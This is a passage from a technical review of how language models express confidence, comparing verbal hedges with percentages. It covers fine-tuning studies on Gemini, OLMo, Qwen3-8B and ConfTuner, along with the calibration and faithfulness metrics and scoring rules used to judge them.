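### Rewording the request

Tian and colleagues' two prompts differed in more than the format of the reply, as did the prompts in most of the other comparisons. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a confidence request's wording alone. They had a model answer a question first and then asked, in seven different ways, how likely that answer was to be right. Because the answer stayed the same, differences in confidence could not come from differences in the answer, as they could in most of the other comparisons.

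Three requests were for a probability, on scales of 0 to 1, 0% to 100% and 0 to 10. Two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The last two offered 13 phrases, once as a plain list and once as lettered options. The researchers converted these phrases to numbers using the same survey values as Tian and colleagues.

Their consistency score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of a model's confidence across the different versions. It was 0.913, so the stated confidence in a single answer typically varied by about 9 points depending on how they asked. When they reworded only the instruction to answer the question, the score was 0.986, a variation of about 1.4 points.

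Averages this high can hide extreme cases. A 123-billion-parameter Mistral model was asked which element has the symbol Ti, using ten versions of the answering instruction. It gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence was 100% for five versions and 0% for the other five.

Changing the scale or key word had less effect than switching to phrases. Part of the effect of phrases comes from the survey table, which has no value above 95% or below 2%. But Xia and colleagues also found that confidence from the phrase prompts correlated less closely with the other versions, which a uniform shift wouldn't cause. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had the most trouble, especially with the lettered options. So a model doesn't simply translate one internal estimate into whichever format the user wants. The study doesn't report which format was better calibrated.

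### Three formats on Llama 3

In *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) report a small comparison that helps separate the effect of wording from the effect of the number of confidence levels. They used Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with confidence expressed in three forms.

| Format | ECE |
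|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.319 |
| Whole number from 0 to 10 | 0.1605 |
| Phrase | 0.1585 |

Nearly all of the phrases' advantage seems to come from their coarser scale. According to the paper, phrases help because they get around the model's difficulty with numbers, but the 0–10 scale also uses numbers and did practically as well. An example in the paper places "Confident" at 10 out of 11, so the phrase list apparently had 11 steps, the same as a scale from 0 to 10. With the number of levels matched, words added a negligible 0.002.

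The table's caption calls this an evaluation of fine-tuned confidence, so the results probably come from training on each format rather than from prompting alone. They cover only one model on one exam.

The same paper shows that such a result cannot be relied on to hold elsewhere. In its main experiments, Jang and colleagues gave the trained models a retrieved document to work from, and judged confidence by whether another model, playing the user, reached the right answer. The 0–10 scale was better calibrated on Natural Questions, with an ECE of 0.19 against 0.45 for phrases, but phrases were better calibrated on BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions, with an ECE of 0.32 against 0.47. Neither format separated right answers from wrong ones on BioASQ, where both AUROCs were within 3 points of guessing.

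### Why the results differ

A format can have a lower ECE just because it expresses less confidence. Suppose a model is right on 30% of a hard set of questions and can't tell which ones. If it states 95% every time, its ECE is 0.65. If it writes "I believe" every time, and people read that as 70%, its ECE is 0.40. On an easy set where it is right 90% of the time, the ECE is 0.05 with the percentage and 0.20 with the words. The AUROC is 0.5 in all four cases because the confidence is the same for every question.

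This would explain why hedges often do better on calibration than on ranking. It also fits Tian and colleagues' results. Percentages had a lower error than survey-scored phrases for four of the five models on TriviaQA, where the models did best, but phrases had the lower error for four of the five on SciQ. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini shows the opposite pattern. Its hedges did worse than its percentages on SimpleQA, where it was right about 20% of the time, and better on NQ-Open, where it was right nearly 60%.

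The better format also varies between generations of the same company's models. Claude 2's percentages had a lower error than its survey-scored phrases on all three sets, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 did far better with hedges.

Studies also use different phrases and assign them different values. For example, Yeh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write their list of hedges. These choices can change the ECE of phrases by more than the typical difference in ECE between phrases and percentages, but they don't affect the ECE of percentages.

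A cleaner test would fix the answer first, as Xia and colleagues did, and then give the model as many phrases as numerical values to choose from. It would refit both formats or neither, and report AUROC alongside ECE. None of these studies does all of this, so a small lead for either format is more likely to reflect the set-up than the model's ability to use words or numbers.

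## Gemini, OLMo and Qwen trained to add hedges to answers

A developer can fine-tune a model to write hedges without the separate predictor that BlenderBot needed. Researchers have done this with Google's Gemini 1.0 and two openly released models, OLMo 2 and Qwen3-8B. The trained models' hedges mostly matched their confidence fairly well. Only the OLMo project also trained a version that states confidence in numbers, and it scored slightly higher than the version that hedges.

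| | Gemini 1.0 | OLMo 2 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the confidence estimate | The model's rating of its own answer, corrected against known answers | Share of other sampled answers that don't contradict it | Agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers |
| Hedges | 16 phrases in eight ranges | Nine phrases | Free wording at five levels |
| Answer in the training text | The model's own | The model's own | The correct one |
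| Numeric version | None | A trained regression layer | Percentages on request, with no training |

### From a self-rating to a phrase

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, used a small and a medium Gemini 1.0 model, each before and after instruction tuning. Their recipe has five steps:

1. The model answers each training question four times, with random sampling so that the answers can differ.
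2. The model then sees the question with one of its answers and judges whether that answer is true or false. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "true", as a share of the probability it gives to either word:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{true}) + P(\text{false})}.$$

3. The researchers correct these scores using questions with known answers. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, 0.9 becomes 0.75. The method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that can never slope downwards, so it may create ties but never swaps the order of two answers.
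4. A phrase table converts the corrected score into a hedge.
5. The hedge joins the answer, and the model trains on the result.

Unlike in Lin and colleagues' training of GPT-3, each answer gets its own target, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question can have different hedges.

| Corrected score | Phrases |
|---|---|
| 100% | certain |
| 87–99% | almost certain, highly likely |
| 75–86% | very good chance, likely |
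| 63–74% | I believe, probably, probable |
| 40–62% | chances are about even |
| 18–39% | I doubt, unlikely |
| 2–17% | little chance, chances are slight, improbable, highly unlikely |
| 0–1% | impossible |

Chaudhry and colleagues capped the number of training examples in each range so that the model couldn't do well by always writing the most common phrase. They kept examples with wrong answers, since removing them made little difference.

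They tested the trained models on 7,993 new questions from TriviaQA and 898 new, unambiguous search queries from AmbigQA. The hedges were well calibrated for both model sizes, with or without earlier instruction tuning. The correction in step 3 probably helped a lot, because it brought the self-ratings close to perfect calibration before any hedges were added to the training data.

The method failed on TruthfulQA, a question set built around common misconceptions. Gemini's self-ratings there were poor, and correcting them with 100 known answers didn't help enough, so the researchers left the set out of the fine-tuning. A model that has learned a popular myth will rate it as true, and a correction that keeps the ratings in the same order can't single out the myths among the answers the model rates highly.

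### Hedges before, inside and after the answer

The researchers tried putting the hedge before the answer, after it, and inside it, as in "There is a very good chance that it is sulphur." They used a language model to rewrite each answer with the hedge inside. Putting the hedge after the answer gave the lowest calibration error on both question sets.

Their explanation is that a hedge at the end can't influence the answer. A language model writes from left to right, and each word depends on the words before it. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and a hedge $h$, the two orders correspond to

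$$P(a \mid q)\,P(h \mid q, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(h \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, h).$$

In the first case, the model answers as usual and then assesses its answer. In the second, it commits to a level of confidence before it has an answer, and then has to find an answer that fits that level.

Suppose a model names the same director in 40% of its samples, with a rating of 70%, and names one of six other people in the rest, each with a rating of 10%. If the hedge comes after the answer, greedy decoding produces that director and "probably". If the hedge comes first, greedy decoding produces a phrase such as "little chance", because 60% of the training examples for the question have a low rating, and then names one of the six less likely people.

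That output could still be well calibrated, since the answer is poor and the hedge expresses low confidence in it. Mathematically, both orders can describe the same mix of answers and hedges, so a model that learned its training data perfectly would be equally calibrated either way. The disadvantage of putting the hedge first must therefore come from imperfect learning. Chaudhry and colleagues cite earlier work in which opening with an expression of high certainty made a model less accurate than opening with a less certain one, which would cause this kind of error.

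### Scoring with the training table

Chaudhry and colleagues scored the trained models by converting each hedge back into a number, using the table from training. "Likely" counts as 80.5%, the middle of its range. This tests whether the model picked the right row of the table, but not whether readers would understand the phrase.

If "likely" and "unlikely" traded places in the table before training, the model would learn to write "unlikely" on answers that are right about 80% of the time. The scoring would count "unlikely" as 80.5%, so the calibration error would stay the same, but readers would be badly misled. The five first names that Lin and colleagues used as labels also scored well but would mean nothing to a reader.

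The table also differs from the Fagen-Ulmschneider survey that Chaudhry and colleagues credit for it. Its ranges look much more like Kent's, with his band for "probable" split in two. Its range for "likely" starts at 75%, above the survey's median of 70%. If Gemini is right on 80.5% of the answers it calls likely, that phrase has an error of zero under the table but 0.105 under the survey's median, because a typical reader would trust those answers too little.

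### Four arguments for words

Chaudhry and colleagues prefer words to percentages, but they did not train Gemini to write percentages for comparison. They argue that words are more intuitive than numbers, fit more naturally into an answer, can show where the uncertainty comes from, and are easier to adapt for later processing such as text-to-speech.

The study had no human readers, so it did not test whether words are more intuitive. Words may well feel more comfortable, but if "intuitive" means that readers infer the intended probability, Mandel and Irwin's experiment suggests that words are less intuitive.

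Hedges read most naturally inside a sentence, but Gemini's were best calibrated at the end, where "70%" would fit as easily as "probably". This weakens the argument that words fit into answers better than percentages do.

The argument that words can show the source of uncertainty is stronger. A bare "70%" looks the same whether the uncertainty comes from a gap in the model's knowledge or from an ambiguous question. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) shows how words can distinguish the two. If the question is ambiguous, such as when the first Harry Potter film came out, a model could begin its reply with "If you mean the global premiere date". If the gap is in its knowledge, such as when an airline first served a meal, it could write that it isn't sure but thinks it was in 1908.

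Gemini's training made no use of this, however. The researchers had removed ambiguous questions, and in their table they treated "I believe" and "probable" as interchangeable, although only "I believe" refers to the speaker's knowledge. A sentence that explains the source of the uncertainty can also include a percentage.

Speech software can read "70 per cent" aloud without trouble, and most other software handles numbers more easily than hedges. Chaudhry and colleagues needed a language model to separate each hedge from its answer before they could score it, while Tao and colleagues extracted percentages with a simple text search. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* notes that hedged answers are often hard to use in downstream tasks.

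### Faithfulness to the model's own uncertainty

The OLMo project judged hedges by a different standard, which Yona and colleagues call faithfulness. They argue that a hedge should reflect how sure the model is, whether or not the answer is true.

They measure how sure a model is of an answer $A$ by asking the question another $k$ times (20 in their tests) and counting contradictions:

$$\mathrm{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of sampled answers that contradict } A}{k}.$$

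"Honolulu" and "Hawaii" don't contradict each other, so a model that gives both as Barack Obama's birthplace still counts as sure. They then estimate the answer's decisiveness, $\mathrm{dec}(A)$, which is the probability a reader would give it based on the wording alone. Another language model makes that estimate. For an answer that makes one claim,

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\mathrm{dec}(A) - \mathrm{conf}(A)|.$$

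If eight of 20 samples contradict an answer, the model's confidence in it is 0.6. A flat statement of that answer has a decisiveness of 1, which is 0.4 above the confidence, so its faithfulness is 0.6. Adding a "probably" that reads as 0.7 narrows the gap to 0.1 and raises faithfulness to 0.9. When an answer makes several claims, the metric averages their gaps.

A plain average of these scores favours confident models. If a model never hedges, its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence, so one that is 80% confident on average scores 0.8 without conveying any uncertainty. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bins by confidence, average the scores within each bin, and average the bins with equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges has a cMFG of about 0.5.

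Without instructions to hedge, none of the five Gemini and GPT models tested did so, and their scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Instructions to hedge helped unevenly. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, but only 0.59 on search queries. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered its PopQA score to 0.53. In a broader survey of models, *MetaFaith* (Liu, Rudner and Cohan, 2025) found that standard prompts bring only marginal gains. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models still typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the same problem.

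These papers treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose hedging has nothing to do with its confidence. That is true of a model that always sounds certain, but not of one that always sounds unsure. If a model attached "chances are about even" to every answer, its decisiveness would be 0.5 throughout, and with confidence $v$ spread evenly from 0 to 1 its score would be

$$1 - \int_0^1 |0.5 - v|\,dv = 0.75.$$

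So a model that added the same stock hedge to every answer would score higher than any result in Yona and colleagues' study. A cMFG below 0.75 isn't good evidence that a model's hedges follow its confidence, and a score slightly above 0.75 needs support from another measure.

Yona and colleagues give two reasons for preferring faithfulness to calibration. First, a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would have to hedge them all equally to be calibrated, which isn't useful, but it can always report its own uncertainty. Second, if a model has learned a conspiracy theory, a hedge based on its accuracy would misrepresent what the model "believes".

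The second reason seems weak from a reader's point of view. Someone who asks a factual question wants to know whether the answer is true, but a model that repeats the same myth in all 20 samples gets a perfect score for stating it without a hedge. The first reason is more practical, because a developer can measure consistency without knowing any correct answers.

### OLMo's hedges from ten sampled answers

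In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) turned this measure into a training method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They applied it to OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and to Tülu 3 8B, which is based on Llama.

The model answers each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. For each answer, a smaller model counts how many of the other nine contradict it, and a phrase table converts the share that don't into a hedge. Suppose six answers name Woody Allen as a film's director and the other four each name a different person. Each Allen answer is consistent with five of the other nine, or 56%, and gets "likely". Each of the other four is consistent with none and gets "impossible". All ten answers can go into the training data, so the model learns hedges for its unusual answers as well as its most common one.

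Because the model trains on its own answers, in roughly the proportions it already gives them, it should learn to hedge without changing its answers. This mostly worked, with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo losing 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the question set and the position of the hedge.

The table below lists the nine phrases, whose values Eikema and colleagues based on the meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues. The last three columns show how often three trained versions of the model used each range on 932 test questions. One version put hedges inside its sentences, one appended them ("It is likely."), and one produced a number instead.

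| Hedge | Confidence | Woven in | Appended | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0–10% | 33.9% | 27.5% | 1.0% |
| Almost impossible | 10–20% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| Unlikely | 20–30% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 23.1% |
| Somewhat doubtful | 30–40% | 15.9% | 15.1% | 21.8% |
| Possible | 40–55% | 7.2% | 7.1% | 23.7% |
| Likely | 55–70% | 6.4% | 7.0% | 11.4% |
| Quite likely | 70–80% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
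| Very likely | 80–90% | 7.5% | 7.1% | 0% |
| Certain | 90–100% | 1.8% | 7.9% | 0% |

More than half of the answers with woven-in hedges used "impossible" or "almost impossible", which makes them strange replies to a question. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model named Bryan Elsley and said he was unlikely to be the director. When it uses "impossible", the lowest term on the scale, it names someone and says that this person cannot be the answer.

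The phrase fits the meta-analysis, but it suggests that the reader should rule out a name that is actually the model's best guess. "There's a small chance" would avoid this problem.

### Woven-in hedges, appended hedges and a regression layer

These are the cMFG scores for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo:

| Version | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
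| Untrained, told to hedge | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained, hedges woven in | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Trained, hedges appended | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Trained, numeric | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Training helped much more than instructions did, and nearly all of the gain carried over to two question sets the model hadn't trained on. Still, 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a stock hedge would score, and 0.73 is below it. The variety in the model's answers shows that it learned more than a stock hedge. On a question about the film *Anything Else*, samples that named Woody Allen had hedges from "quite likely" to "certain", while one that named someone else had "almost impossible".

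For the numeric version, Eikema and colleagues added a regression layer, a small network that takes OLMo's internal activations for a question and an answer and outputs a number between 0 and 1. They trained it together with OLMo, using squared error. Because OLMo didn't have to learn to write numbers as text, the result shows how well it can estimate its own consistency, but not how well it could write "70%" in a reply.

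The regression layer also never predicted a value above 0.80, and 98% of its predictions fell between 0.1 and 0.7. Squared error encourages this because, when a network can't distinguish the answers the model would repeat from similar ones it wouldn't, predicting their average value minimizes the expected error. cMFG also rewards mid-range predictions, since even a constant 0.5 would score 0.75. This version has the highest score, but a developer who wanted to show users only the answers with at least 90% confidence would get none from it.

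The lead of 0.03 over woven-in hedges is too small to settle anything about the formats. Part of it could be rounding. If a phrase covers a range of width $w$ and readers take it to mean the midpoint, it will be off by $w/4$ on average. Over the nine ranges, the average loss is

$$\sum \frac{w^2}{4} = \frac{7 \times 0.1^2 + 2 \times 0.15^2}{4} \approx 0.029.$$

Rounding could therefore account for at most about 0.03, and for less when the model picked the wrong phrase. The hedged versions also relied on GPT-5 to judge how decisive each answer sounded, while the regression layer's output needed no interpretation.

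Changing the words had almost as large an effect as replacing them with numbers. Eikema and colleagues retrained the model with nine other hedges, including "highly improbable", "maybe" and "definite", and it scored 0.80. It also scored 0.80 when the training data switched randomly between the two lists. They gave GPT-5 the new list's values for scoring, so this result has the same limitation as Gemini's. The training method works with different vocabularies, but the test can't show which vocabulary readers understand better.

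Woven-in hedges beat appended ones on all three models, with the largest gap on Tülu (0.71 to 0.59), whereas appended hedges did better on Gemini. Chaudhry and colleagues' explanation doesn't predict this, because the woven-in hedge comes before the answer in the published examples ("It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director"). Eikema and colleagues suggest that natural phrasing is easier to learn.

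The judge, GPT-5, may also be partly responsible. An appended hedge produces text like "Bryan Elsley was the director. It is impossible.", and GPT-5 might not connect the second sentence with the first. Of the appended version's 196 answers with faithfulness below 0.5, 72% had one of the two lowest hedges, compared with 48% of its answers overall. Eikema and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.92 between GPT-5's readings and their own, but they checked only woven-in hedges. Both rankings may also be right, because one study measured calibration and the other faithfulness.

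Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. If all ten samples give the same false answer, the model is trained to call that answer certain. The Gemini method would catch some of these cases because its correction step compares confidence with the truth, but it needs questions with known answers.

### Qwen3-8B and a learned reading of hedges

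Tao and colleagues, who compared hedges and percentages across ten models, also fine-tuned one, Qwen3-8B, to hedge without being told to.

To collect examples of natural hedging, the researchers first gave four leading models 200 questions from SimpleQA with the correct answers. They asked each model for ten sentences per question at each of five levels of confidence. For a question about how old the pianist Ken Noda was when he played at the White House, the sentences included the phrases "exactly 20", "likely 20", "I'd guess" and "there's a chance", and those at the lowest level were refusals to answer. Crowdworkers rated 10,000 of the 40,000 sentences from 0 to 100 for how confident they sounded.

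The mapper, the small model that also scored hedges in the ten-model comparison, was trained on these ratings. It runs in about a second, while GPT-5 takes ten minutes. GPT-5 had a typical error of nearly 17 points when it used Yona and colleagues' instructions for judging decisiveness, which made it even less accurate than in that comparison. Studies that use such a judge to score free wording may therefore have noisy scores.

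The crowdworker ratings behind the mapper partly reflect the researchers' own ratings, because the instructions included four rated examples, among them "I believe" at 60 and "It might have been" at 30. The test set is also unbalanced, with 988 of its 1,622 sentences at the moderate level and only 64 at the high level. Even so, this is the only one of the three projects that didn't score hedges with the same table it used for training.

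For the fine-tuning, Tao and colleagues sampled ten answers from Qwen3-8B to each of the 200 questions and measured how closely the answers agreed in meaning. They divided this measure of agreement into five equal ranges and paired each question with 40 of the prepared sentences at the matching level, which made 8,000 examples.

The level of confidence comes from Qwen's own answers, but the prepared sentences contain the correct answer, which Qwen may never have given. If Qwen always gives the same wrong age for Noda, it trains on confident statements that he was 20, the correct age. The OLMo recipe avoids this mismatch by attaching each hedge to the answer it describes.

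| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Open: ECE | NQ-Open: AUROC | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, on request | 0.659 | 0.569 | 0.807 | 0.634 |
| Hedges, no instruction | 0.440 | 0.501 | 0.778 | 0.479 |
| Hedges, on request | 0.407 | 0.565 | 0.715 | 0.663 |
| Hedges, after training | 0.284 | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.577 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.388 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.749 |

On NQ-Open, the hedges the model was trained to add had a calibration error of 0.284, against 0.659 for percentages. But Tao and colleagues prompted the model for percentages without training it to give them, so the comparison mixes the effect of the format with the effect of training.

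More than half of the gap in ECE can arise without better self-knowledge. In the second row, the model had no training or instructions, and its wording was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.501), but its ECE was still 0.22 lower than that of percentages. This is probably just because plain sentences were scored as less confident than the high percentages the model tends to state.

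The second and fourth rows show the effect of training more clearly, because in both the model saw the same kind of question with no request to hedge. On NQ-Open, AUROC rose from 0.501 to 0.733. That is about as high as the AUROC from agreement among samples, which supplied the training signal, but the trained model needs only one answer per question. Some of the gain may come from refusals, which count as zero confidence here, since the model was trained to decline at the lowest confidence level.

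Training worked less well on SimpleQA, although the training questions came from it. Trained hedges did worse on both scores than hedges the model gave on request. The smaller Qwen model's ECE of 0.755 almost certainly reflects overconfidence, since even GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% of SimpleQA right. If so, the Qwen model sounded at least 75% sure on average.

The training signal had a milder form of the same fault (an ECE of 0.486), because a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. Correcting the signal against known answers, as Chaudhry and colleagues did for Gemini, might have reduced the problem. To compare words with percentages, Tao and colleagues would also have had to train a second copy of Qwen3-8B to state percentages based on the same ten samples.

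## ConfTuner: trained on percentages, tested on words

Researchers who trained Gemini, OLMo and Qwen to hedge first had to estimate each model's confidence so they could match hedges to answers. Training on numbers doesn't always require this estimate. *ConfTuner* fine-tunes a model to state its confidence as a number, using only whether each answer was right. The trained models also got better at separating right answers from wrong ones when asked to state their confidence in words, although the prompt in the main test told them what the words meant.

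### Proper scoring rules

A trainer can compare a stated percentage directly with whether the answer was correct. One outcome doesn't show what the percentage should have been, but over many answers, the average penalty under a proper scoring rule is lowest when the percentage matches the success rate.

Let $\eta$ be the true chance that an answer is correct, $p$ the stated confidence and $y$ the outcome (1 or 0). A scoring rule $S(p,y)$, with lower scores better, is proper if

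$$\mathbb{E}[S(\eta,y)] \le \mathbb{E}[S(p,y)] \quad \text{for every } p,$$

so that on average no other number beats the true chance. The Brier score is proper. So is the logarithmic score, which is $-\ln p$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one.

The plain distance between confidence and outcome is not proper. Its expected value is

$$\eta(1-p) + (1-\eta)p = \eta + (1-2\eta)p.$$

If an answer has a 0.67 chance of being right, the expected loss is $0.67 - 0.34p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$. A model trained with this loss would learn to state 100% confidence in any answer more likely right than wrong.

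*ConfTuner* needs no confidence labels, so training takes less data and time. It used one answer to each of 2,000 questions and took four minutes on four GPUs. SaySelf, an earlier method that estimates confidence from agreement among sampled answers, used 100 answers to each of 90,000 questions and took two hours.

### The tokenized Brier score

The model answers a question and then writes "Confidence:" followed by a number. The method takes the token probabilities for the permitted levels, 0 to $N$, and rescales them so that they add up to 1. If $q_i$ is the resulting probability of level $i$, which stands for a confidence of $i/N$, the loss is

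$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its number at random from those probabilities. For a right answer it is lowest with all the probability on $N$, and for a wrong one with all of it on 0. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right has to compromise, and the proof identifies the best compromise:

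1. Average over the outcome. By the same formula that gave the cost of GPT-3's five labels, the expected penalty for level $i$ is
$$\eta(1-\eta) + \left(\tfrac{i}{N}-\eta\right)^2.$$
2. Average over the levels. The expected loss is
$$\eta(1-\eta) + \sum_i q_i\left(\tfrac{i}{N}-\eta\right)^2.$$
3. The first term doesn't depend on the model's choice of number. The second is a weighted average of squared distances, and a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest member.
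4. The smallest squared distance belongs to the level nearest $\eta$, so the loss is lowest when that level has all the probability.

If the true chance is 0.67 and the scale runs from 0 to 100, the first term is $0.67 \times 0.33 = 0.221$. The rest depends on where the model puts its probability:

| Probability over the levels | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| All on 67 | 0.221 |
| Half on 57, half on 77 | 0.231 |
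| All on 97 | 0.311 |
| 67% on 100, 33% on 0 | 0.442 |

The last row also averages 67%, so regression-aware fine-tuning, which scores the average, would give it the same score as the first row. The tokenized Brier score also penalizes spread, which suits a chatbot because its users see one number rather than the average.

On a scale of 0 to 9, the best level is 6, which counts as 6/9, or 66.7%. A 7 counts as 78%, though many readers would probably take it as 70%.

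The proof shows where the minimum is, but not whether training will reach it. The researchers note that data quality, model architecture and the optimisation process all affect how well calibrated the trained model is.

### From numbers to "high", "medium" and "low"

ConfTuner trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B on HotpotQA, whose questions usually take several steps of reasoning. It tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on four other sets: TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school mathematics) and StrategyQA (questions with unstated reasoning steps). When the models stated confidence as numbers, average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral. Average accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points.

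Then they asked the same models for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, with no further training. These are the average AUROCs over the five sets:

| Model | Words, untrained | Words, trained | Numbers, untrained | Numbers, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.572 | 0.651 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.629 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral | 0.519 | 0.664 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Nearly all the improvement from training on percentages carried over to words. Llama gained 0.079 with words and 0.082 with numbers, and Qwen gained slightly more with words than with numbers. The trained models still did better with numbers, which the researchers attribute to the words offering only three levels. By contrast, LACIE, which trains a model against a simulated listener, made Llama and Qwen worse at using the three words.

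The test is easier than it sounds because the prompt defined "high" as 66–100%, "medium" as 33–66% and "low" as 0–33%, and gave three worked examples. A model that had learned to estimate a percentage only had to pick the matching word. The result is good evidence that the estimate carries over to a different output format, but we can learn little from it about whether the model understands "likely" the way people do.

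The researchers reported only AUROC for this test, saying that the three words have no exact probabilities. But they could have calculated ECE using the midpoints of their own ranges. The averages also hide failures such as Ministral's on StrategyQA, where its words had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, no better than guessing.

### Hedges in the model's own words

In a harder test, the prompt gave the trained Llama no list of words to choose from and asked it to express its uncertainty when answering. It wrote things like "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". GPT-4o then read each answer and estimated the confidence it implied, from 0 to 100%.

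| Llama, average over five sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, untrained | 0.191 | 0.624 |
| Hedges, trained on percentages | 0.148 | 0.682 |
| Percentages, untrained | 0.277 | 0.592 |
| Percentages, trained on percentages | 0.108 | 0.674 |

Before training, the hedges were better calibrated than the percentages. Training reversed this, though the hedges then ranked answers about as well as the percentages did. Most of the remaining gap in ECE comes from HotpotQA, the set used for training, where ECE was 0.041 for percentages and 0.164 for hedges. On the other four sets, it averaged 0.125 for percentages and 0.144 for hedges.

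Part of that small gap may come from errors in GPT-4o's readings. When Tao and colleagues checked the newer GPT-5 on a similar task, it was typically off by about 14 points. The ConfTuner experiment used no human readers and tested only Llama.

A later test found that the model's final number did not always match the confidence it mentioned in its reasoning. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers. On three unfamiliar question sets, ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.125. But about 22% of the trained model's responses also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28% of those the final number differed from it by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% before training. In a typical case, the reasoning ended with "maybe around 60%" and the model then stated 20.

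The loss applies only to the final number, so it doesn't require the number in the reasoning to match. Xi and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model on text in which they had changed both numbers together. They took the new values from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. This cut disagreements to 0.1%, with an ECE of 0.113.

The *ConfTuner* experiment also gives some support for training on correctness alone. On the unfamiliar sets, *ConfTuner*'s loss gave an ECE of 0.125 and an AUROC of 0.815. Training instead on the share of a question's 20 sampled answers that were right, which is close to what Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3, gave an ECE of 0.227 and an AUROC of 0.747. The two versions started from different checkpoints of the model, so the training signal wasn't the only difference.

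### Ten levels or 101, and how models split numbers

The ConfTuner paper compares two training scales, but only for Llama on HotpotQA. Training on 0–9 gave an ECE of 0.061 and an AUROC of 0.725, and training on 0–100 gave 0.041 and 0.738.

Rounding doesn't obviously explain the difference in ECE. If the true chances are spread evenly around each level, overstatements and understatements cancel out, and even a ten-level scale can have an ECE close to zero. The difference could reflect how well the model learned each scale, or random variation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B, the better scale depended on the kind of question.

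For its main results, ConfTuner used a 0–100 scale for Llama and a 0–9 scale for Qwen and Ministral. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that the models split numbers into tokens differently. The loss uses the model's probabilities at a single point in the text, so every confidence level has to be a single token.

Llama can meet that condition on a scale of 0–100, but Qwen can't. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) explains that newer Llama versions have one token for every number of up to three digits, whereas Qwen models use one token per digit. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists "100" as one token for Llama 3 and three for Qwen. Qwen's first token is "6" whether it is about to write "6", "60" or "67".

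The evidence for Ministral is less direct. *Benford's Curse* (2025) lists Mistral 7B among the models that split numbers into single digits. *ConfTuner* describes Ministral as an enhanced variant of Mistral 7B, but the two models may split numbers differently.

Wang and colleagues got round the restriction by having their Qwen model begin its confidence with "0." and then taking its probabilities for the next digit, which always fits in one token. This still gives only ten levels, but averaging over them, as Lin and colleagues did with labels, can give values in between.

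### Rewarding a stated number

Reinforcement learning can use a scoring rule regardless of how many tokens the confidence number takes. The model writes an answer and a number, a program calculates a reward from the number and the outcome, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely.

Suppose the answer is fixed and the reward is $-(y-p)^2$. The expected reward over the numbers the model might write is then the negative of the tokenized Brier score. Reinforcement learning and *ConfTuner* therefore have the same optimum, but reinforcement learning estimates the expectation from the numbers the model samples, while *ConfTuner* calculates it over all of them. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes a related point about models that choose among options: a sampled reward can follow the gradient of the Brier score on average, but sampling is necessary only when the trainer can't observe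 how the other options would have turned out. With stated confidence, the trainer can calculate every number's score from the outcome.

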